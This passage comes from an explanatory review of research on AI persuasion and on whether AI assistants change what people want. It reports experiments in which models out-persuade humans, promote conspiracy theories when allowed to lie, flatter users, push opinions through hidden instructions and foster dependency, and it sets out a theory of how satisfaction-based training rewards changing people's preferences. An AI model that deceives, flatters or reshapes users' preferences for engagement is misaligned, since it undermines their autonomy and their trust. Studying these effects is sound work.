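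The best recent evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100 and then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a persuader who tried to raise that rating. The persuader was either a person or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and participants weren't told which.

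| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, after about 10,000 conversations in a typical career | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with an AI coaching tool | 9.7 |
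| AI models | An instruction to argue with information | About 13 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, and the best could earn a £1,000 prize. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Coaching improved their results by about a point, which could easily be due to chance. No debater reliably did better than the models' average.

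A 13-point rise would take someone from 45, slightly against a proposal, to 58, slightly in favour. Among people who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up in support, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Some of these people might have changed their answers anyway, but the average gap between AI and human persuaders was 16.5 percentage points, so the AI persuaded about one more opponent in every six than the humans did.

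Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 of the participants rated the same proposals again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's remaining effect is small, but it is hard to explain if people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

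### Voters and conspiracy theories

Opinions on a policy proposal may be fairly easy to change, because many people have no firm view. A choice between presidential candidates should be harder to influence. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were about ten points. These are larger than the usual effects of video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

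Conspiracy theories ought to be harder still. In an influential experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Later trials have found similar results. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and it lets researchers compare results from different scales.)

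Chatbots seem to reduce conspiracy beliefs mostly through their arguments, rather than because people trust a machine to be neutral. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues work even when people think they are talking with a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite people recognizing them as AI, not because of it. Trust still matters, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports that a chatbot is worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people see it as politically biased.

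### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. It tested 19 models with 76,977 British participants on 707 political issues, and again measured agreement in points out of 100. The researchers varied the model's instructions, training and size, and the information it had about each participant.

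Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to people's moral values was less effective than the simple instruction to persuade, as was drawing out people's own experiences, a technique canvassers use. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

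That is only a correlation, but the contest with the debaters provides a more direct test. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it doesn't prove that the claims alone gave the AI its advantage. However, the number of claims predicted a conversation's effect better than the number of words did.

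It isn't clear why more claims should persuade people better. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The last possibility is the most worrying, because anyone can produce a long list of claims for a bad case.

Training specifically for persuasion also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers built a reward model like the one used in RLHF, except that it predicted how far a reply would change someone's opinion instead of how much a rater would like it. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least twelve possible replies and sent the one that scored highest. This added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify. One small model rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least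 as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

Training a model with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. A small group with a good training method could therefore build a persuasive system without owning the largest model.

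Evidence conflicts on whether personal data makes AI systems more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about them. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds that someone would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with a human who had no information. That increase would turn an even chance into a 64% chance. The comparison replaces a human with a machine and also adds personal data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the data. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), found that the odds were 21% higher for GPT-4 without the data than for a human, a difference that could be due to chance.

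In the much larger 2025 experiments, personal data added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results suggest that personal data matters less in political persuasion than many people fear. But the researchers gave the models a few facts and questionnaire answers, whereas an assistant like Ruth's can draw on months of conversations.

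### Persuasion and accuracy

Factual claims persuade people better than emotional or moral appeals do. This is fairly good news, because under Ratoff's account of mental autonomy, giving someone reasons is a permissible way to influence them. But the claims also have to be true. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. The system's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

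However, the features that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The share of accurate claims from the newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when researchers instructed it to use information. Overall, this version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would have an effect of about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average system they tested.

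False claims don't seem to persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make many claims runs out of good ones. If so, the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable. In the contest with the debaters, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less so.

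The bigger problem is that people in that contest could barely tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which participants earned a reward for a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers, so it raised participants' accuracy in the first case and lowered it in the second. Claude's influence weakened over repeated interactions but the humans' did not, so some participants may have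 learned to be wary of Claude.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. When the models were allowed to lie, they could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than did those who heard the case against it.

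The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguments for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments for it. Models told to give only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. It is hard to make a convincing case for a false theory using only true statements, but selective true statements can still steer someone's choice, as when Tom's assistant makes the case for coffee and doesn't mention tea.

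These results suggest that people respond to what look like good reasons and depend on somebody else to make sure the reasons are good. Instructing a model to be truthful helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In a commentary on the election experiments, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

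### From opinions to actions

People who change their opinion on a survey may not act differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked people to add their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with an AI lasting about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

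The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the models to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The best strategy for getting signatures combined all the others, including appeals to emotion and helping people plan how they would act. All eight increased signing by between 16 and 24 percentage points, and this narrow range makes it hard to detect any relationship between a strategy's effect on signing and its effect on opinions. Still, the models changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition and increased signing mainly among people who did, so much of the effect on behaviour came from getting people to act on views they already held.

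In the fourth experiment of the debater study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a company that had fundraised for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

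Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are real actions, but neither requires much sacrifice. We can't tell from these experiments whether a chatbot could talk someone into leaving a job or stopping a medicine.

### Eight weeks of hints

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part and chose the subject of the conversation. Outside a study, people can ignore a chatbot that starts arguing about tax policy. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people can talk about whatever they like. They built their own AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting to know it. For the next eight weeks, the researchers gave one group a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone,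 whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hints shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The open argument shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. The open argument moved the vote by 21 percentage points and the hints by one point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

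The hints were rare. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3% of conversations, and 40% of people in the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, which was still only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations among people who received at least one hint because of the secret instructions. The hints were also short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open argument.

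The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two methods, because the researchers measured the open argument's effect straight after the conversation, whereas many of the hints were days or weeks old when their effect was measured. In people whose conversations had given the assistant an opening in the previous 24 hours, the effect of receiving the argument was about 0.14 standard deviations. That is still well under half the effect of the open argument, and this group may differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

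People who received the secret hints were also slightly more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose assistant pushed harder would probably change more people's minds but also lose more customers.

This experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing something like Tom's coffee campaign, and it suggests that such a campaign would usually achieve very little. But it tested a political opinion rather than a taste in drinks, and it was shorter than Tom's eight-month campaign. The researchers also gave the model mild instructions and didn't train it specifically to persuade. The participants knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive material, which could have made them more wary. On the other hand, the researchers had two advantages that a company trying to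 influence an election would lack, because they chose an issue on which they expected people to change their minds easily and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI could persuade people as well outside the laboratory as in it, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, and says it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are. A lack of visible effects is some evidence that the effects are small. But a shift of one or two percentage points could decide a close election, and it would be very hard to attribute to chatbots.

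The hints were weak partly because the assistant had to bring up a subject that its users hadn't asked about. But Ben asked his assistant about the restaurant and read everything it wrote, and researchers usually have to pay people for that kind of attention. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections and voting made up only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. Everyday questions about money and work were more common, at 4.5% of conversations on the researchers' own platform. If Ben's assistant had given him a one-sided case for opening the restaurant, he could have lost his savings.

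## Do AI systems change what people want?

People can change their minds about a universal basic income without wanting anything different in their own lives. Ruth's and Tom's complaints are about changes in what they want. She has come to prefer the assistant to her sister, and he has come to prefer coffee to tea. Researchers have studied such changes much less than political persuasion, and they have measured at least four different things.

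If Ruth says in a survey that chatting with an AI every evening is a good way to live, she is stating an attitude. If she cancels lunch with her sister, she is making a choice. If she misses the assistant whenever the app is down, she wants more of the system itself. If family comes to matter less to her in general, one of her lasting values has changed. Any of these can happen without the others. She might cancel lunch because she has a cold, or miss the assistant while caring about her sister as much as ever. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) similarly draws on research in psychology and economics to describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through goals and identity to abstract values. These layers can conflict.

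### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Some writing tools suggest how to finish a sentence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such suggestions also affect what the writer thinks. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two groups received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. A control group wrote without help.

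People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some of this was laziness, since people who finished quickly were influenced the most. But the assistant wrote only about one sentence in nine entirely by itself, and people who spent four to six minutes on their posts were still influenced.

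Participants' attitudes also shifted, though by less. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. The survey took place in the same session, so it couldn't measure whether the change lasted.

Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those it agreed with said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with.

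Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues later ran two similar experiments with more than 2,500 people, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Views on these subjects are closer to preferences, because they concern what people want a government to do. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions. A disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes, like those on commercial chatbots, didn't prevent this shift. About three-quarters of those who had help called it reasonable and balanced.

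*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites a further finding from the same work that an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text. Giving people arguments they hadn't considered informs their preferences, which is usually harmless, but information alone can't explain this difference. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that the interface draws a writer's attention to the suggestion, and that the writer then adapts it to their own tone, experience and reasoning, in effect making the assistant's case for it. That study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect, so this explanation is only plausible.

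### Flattery and the decision to apologize

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they weren't at fault in 51% of these cases.

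Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's conduct as reasonable and another to treat it as unreasonable. On seven-point scales, people who talked with the first version rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who talked with the second. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour. In a separate experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. The difference in how right they felt was about twice as large as in the chatbot discussions, and the difference in willingness to make amends was about three times as large.

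These results are weaker evidence about flattery than they seem, because the experiments compared it only with criticism, not with a neutral chatbot or no chatbot. The flattery may have made people less willing to apologize, or the criticism may have made them more willing, and the experiments can't separate the two effects. They also measured only what people said they would do, not whether they apologized.

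It is also unclear whether anyone's wants changed. A man who thinks he did nothing wrong has no reason to apologize, even if he cares as much as ever about treating his friends fairly. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to raise their point of view, so it may have influenced people by leaving things out. If so, the man's complaint is about a distorted belief, and hearing his friend's side might be enough to correct it.

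There is better evidence that AI affects what people do, including the experiments on petitions and charitable donations. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But people can follow advice without any change in what they want. Ben, for example, gave up his restaurant on his assistant's advice because he had never wanted to lose his savings.

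*Who's in Charge?* used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 5,600 contained signs that someone had acted against their own values under Claude's influence. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about one conversation in 2,100, someone had adopted a false belief, and some of these people ended relationships or lost money as a result.

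Both rates are uncertain. Many people who regret a message never return to tell the assistant, so the true figures may be higher. But when events are this rare, even a small false-alarm rate in the classifier would inflate the count considerably. The risk also varies widely by topic. Conversations about software rarely raised any concern, while about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

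People who regret a message still have the preferences that make them regret it, so the assistant changed their behavior but not their preferences. This is a real harm, but it is nearly the opposite of what happened to Alice, whose preferences changed and who never felt regret.

### Liking the assistant and wanting it

In both flattery experiments, people said they were about 13% more likely to use the flattering AI again than the critical one. This suggests that an assistant can increase demand for itself, but one conversation can't show whether that demand grows with use.

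Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for a month. They started from a distinction psychologists make in addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer taste good.

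The researchers identified a pattern of activity inside an open model, Llama 3.1, that made the model seek a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to produce five versions of the model. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

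At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But people with the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this gap widened over time. It averaged about six points over the month. At the end, they were also about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for how inclined they had been at the start.

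In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the warm versions had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship. Repeated use seems to matter, although Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two trials. In the first trial, the month of warm conversations did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. That figure is hard to interpret on its own because both measures are imprecise, so some people would show this pattern by chance. The difference between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who discussed their emotions and personal lives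 with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, one more showed it.

This trial is the closest anyone has come to testing Ruth's situation, and its results support her. The effects were strongest when the AI was moderately warm, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth. Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most of the results, which is some evidence that an assistant doesn't have to know someone well to make them attached. The trial didn't test an assistant that adapts its compliments to whatever keeps the user talking, as Ruth's did.

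Another limitation of the trial is that participants talked with the AI on a fixed schedule, so their usage couldn't show how much they wanted it. Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did. On average, people with warm versions were not detectably more likely to do so than people with cold ones. The evidence that warmth makes people want more of the AI therefore comes mostly from what participants said.

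### Values

Values guide choices across many situations and usually take years to change. An AI that changed them would be doing something more serious than Tom's assistant did.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim to have found such a change in their study *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They had 53 people rate the immorality of various actions, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it. For other actions, a second chatbot made neutral conversation. Two weeks later, the high ratings had fallen from an average of 7.5 to 6.8 among the 47 people who returned. The low ratings had risen from 3.2 to 4.7 among the 26 with complete results for them. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed.

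However, extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion, because they are partly due to chance. The chatbot pushed every rating in the direction it would probably have drifted anyway. The neutral condition is an imperfect check on this because its ratings averaged close to the midpoint, so upward and downward drift would roughly cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule the problem out, but comparing equally extreme ratings with and without persuasion would have been simpler.

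Even if the whole effect is real, "values" is too strong a word for what changed. People changed their ratings of the particular actions they had discussed, but how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently, and nobody tested whether they judged new cases differently. The changes were in stated attitudes about moral questions, and they lasted for two weeks.

Rahman and colleagues measured values more directly, using chatbots that weren't meant to persuade anyone. They asked 200 Americans to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants rated from one to six how closely they resembled people in short descriptions. The researchers used these ratings to compare the weight each person gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence,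 and to social values, such as tradition and care for others.

For the second dilemma, three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with the summary, the conversations shifted people towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points (about a third to a half of a standard deviation). All three systems had much the same effect. By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

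The conversations seem to have made ambition more prominent in people's minds for a few minutes, without making them more ambitious people. Their concern for others barely fell in absolute terms. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, which may have contributed to the effect.

A temporary shift can still matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts. A person who accepts the job in the other city right after the conversation will still have to move, even once their old priorities return. The researchers didn't record whether the advice people wrote became more self-interested, so there is no evidence that the shift affected any decision.

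*Who's in Charge?* looked through a sample of real conversations for people who had actually made value judgments that weren't their own, and found none. The paper rightly doesn't treat this as reassuring, since someone whose values had truly changed might not regret it.

### What people would have wanted anyway

Preferences also change when no AI is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's dependants, criminal record and expected years of life gained. Each session contained 60 choices. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. The main results come from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over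 up to two weeks.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Someone who saw the same pair of patients ten times and picked the same one eight times would have a rate of 20%. People were least consistent when the choice was hard, with several considerations on each side.

At these rates, comparing a person's answers before and after they use an AI is almost useless for judging whether the AI changed that person. Suppose everyone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, at random. If we ask 100 people the same question twice, about 32 will answer differently the second time. (The two answers differ when exactly one of them is the unusual one, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8.) If they had used an AI assistant in between, someone could easily attribute all 32 changes to it.

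Averaging over many people removes much of the random variation, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, but it doesn't remove changes in the same direction. Many of the more consistent participants came to rely more heavily on the one feature they considered most important. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they really thought. We can't tell which from their choices alone, and the difference matters because a sensible assistant would ignore a change caused by tiredness but respect a considered change of mind.

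A comparison group helps researchers separate an assistant's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. If researchers randomly assign people to use an assistant or not, both groups will get tired, gain practice and read the same news, so any difference between them beyond what chance would produce is the assistant's effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, people became sadder about ending their conversations as the weeks went on, even with the cold versions of the assistant. Without those versions, the researchers would have overestimated the effect of warmth.

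What the effect means also depends on the comparison. Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of warmth relative to coldness, which helps in deciding how to design an assistant. Their result doesn't show how Ruth would have felt if she had spent those evenings on the phone to her sister.

Both groups also have to answer the same questions, because asking about preferences can change them. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Asking people what they used to think doesn't solve the problem either, since someone like Tom might sincerely misremember how much he used to like tea. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants after the task what they had believed before it, those answers had also shifted slightly towards the assistant's view.

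Ruth couldn't learn even from a perfect trial whether the assistant changed her in particular. Kirk and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 25% of people with a warm version came to want it more while liking it less, compared with roughly 21% of people with a cold one. If warmth protected nobody from this, it accounts for about one in six of the cases in the warm group. The other five in six would have happened with a cold version too, and the data don't show which people were changed by warmth. This is a problem for the EU's laws on manipulation, which depend on what a person would otherwise have decided.

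For a single person, the only substitute for a comparison group is a forecast of what they would have wanted without the influence. The forecast has to be based on earlier evidence about them and be accurate enough that a departure from it is evidence of influence. Keswani and colleagues trained simple AI models to predict each participant's choices. In one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people with the least stable preferences than for those with the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also usually got worse over time. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for the people whose preferences change most. The study measured changes over days, whereas Ruth and Tom used their assistants for months.

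### How strong the case is

There is strong evidence that an AI can shift what people say they favour. Several randomized experiments by different teams have found this effect, and participants often did not notice it. The effects of writing assistants are modest, though, and nobody knows how long they last.

There is fairly strong evidence that using an AI system makes people want more of it. Most of this evidence comes from one research team, but the trial was large, lasted a month and compared randomly assigned groups. The main doubt is whether people who say they want more AI companionship go on to seek it.

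AI clearly affects some choices, but the case that it does so by changing what people want is weak. False beliefs, good advice and momentary pressure explain most known examples at least as well as a change in preferences does.

There is almost no evidence on whether AI systems change people's lasting values. The best measurements found a shift that faded within one session, and nobody has run a trial long enough to detect slow change, which people would have most reason to fear. The companies that run these systems could most easily run such a trial, by randomly giving some users a different version and asking all users the same questions a year later.

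## Why can training an assistant to satisfy people reward changing them?

Until somebody runs such a trial, the main reason to expect AI systems to change people's lasting preferences is theoretical. If developers train a system to get high scores from a person, it can raise those scores by doing what the person already likes or by changing what the person likes. Carroll and colleagues used a model called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) to work out when changing the person's preferences earns higher scores.

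An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that makes a series of decisions. The world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state (perhaps partly by chance), and the system receives a number, the reward. The function that determines the reward never changes. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the total reward.

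A DR-MDP drops that last assumption. The person has a cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change which state the person is in.

A DR-MDP is ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where S is the set of states of the world, Θ is the set of cognitive states θ, and A is the set of actions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step. Two cognitive states can give the same step different scores, so there is no single total reward until somebody decides which cognitive states' scores to add up.

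The model doesn't separate preferences from beliefs. Alice's reward function may change when she learns how salty the soup is, just as it may when her assistant uses flattery to get her to abandon her diet. Carroll and colleagues would generally prefer not to count a change of belief alone as a change in preferences, but they doubt that existing methods of learning what people want can distinguish the two.

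### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob gives −100 to being shown a conspiracy theory and 10 to being left alone. The changed Bob gives +100 to being shown one and −100 to being left alone. (The scores for doing nothing come from a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.)

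Suppose Bob starts with his original outlook and scores each step as he sees it at the time.

| Number of steps | Total if the system always shows conspiracy theories | Total if it always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 5 | 300 | 50 |

The first conspiracy theory loses the system 100 points because the original Bob hates it, and each later one gains 100. After two steps, the system has only broken even, so doing nothing is still better. From the third step, changing Bob scores higher, and its lead grows by 90 points a step. The exact score for doing nothing hardly matters, since changing Bob would still score higher after three steps if doing nothing scored 33 points a step.

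The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the changed Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing them. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this "normatively ambiguous" because no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

The mathematics can't determine whether the original or the changed person's scores should count. The original Bob may seem obviously right, but many people would side with the changed Diana in the second example, which has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

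### Whose scores to add up

Every training method makes this choice anyway, usually implicitly. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets, three of which matter most for understanding current systems. All three sum R_θ(s, a, s′) over the steps and differ only in which θ they use.

Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning mostly evaluate each step using the person's cognitive state at that moment. The reward is usually engagement, such as a click. This is the target in the table above, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

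Defending this result on the grounds that Bob ends up happier assumes that the two Bobs score things on the same scale. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, that assumption rewards a system for influencing a person who would rather be left alone both before and after the change. The original person gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the changed person gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. Influencing them earns more because the changed person gives both options higher scores.

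Developers could instead learn what a person wants at the start and use that reward function throughout. This protects the original Bob, since the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, and to bring him back if he happens to drift away. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later wouldn't necessarily help, because someone whose preferences are locked in may simply repeat them. (This target can even change people, as when satisfying an early ambition leads someone into a life they come to dislike.)

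The third target uses the person's final cognitive state to score everything that came before. For Bob, this is the worst of the three, because the original Bob's objection no longer counts and changing him is rewarded from the first step. A single conspiracy theory scores 100, while doing nothing scores 10.

RLHF resembles this third target because raters judge an answer only after reading it. The comparison treats each word, or part of a word, as a step and assumes that raters start every answer in the same frame of mind. Carroll and colleagues admit that this somewhat stretches the idea of preference change. If a step is a whole answer instead, RLHF looks more like training a system to plan only one step ahead.

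In ordinary RLHF, the raters are usually paid workers, not the people who later use the assistant. The training rewards whatever sways the raters, and it affects users to the extent that the same things sway them. Training on users' own ratings directly rewards whatever sways the users.

### How far ahead the system plans

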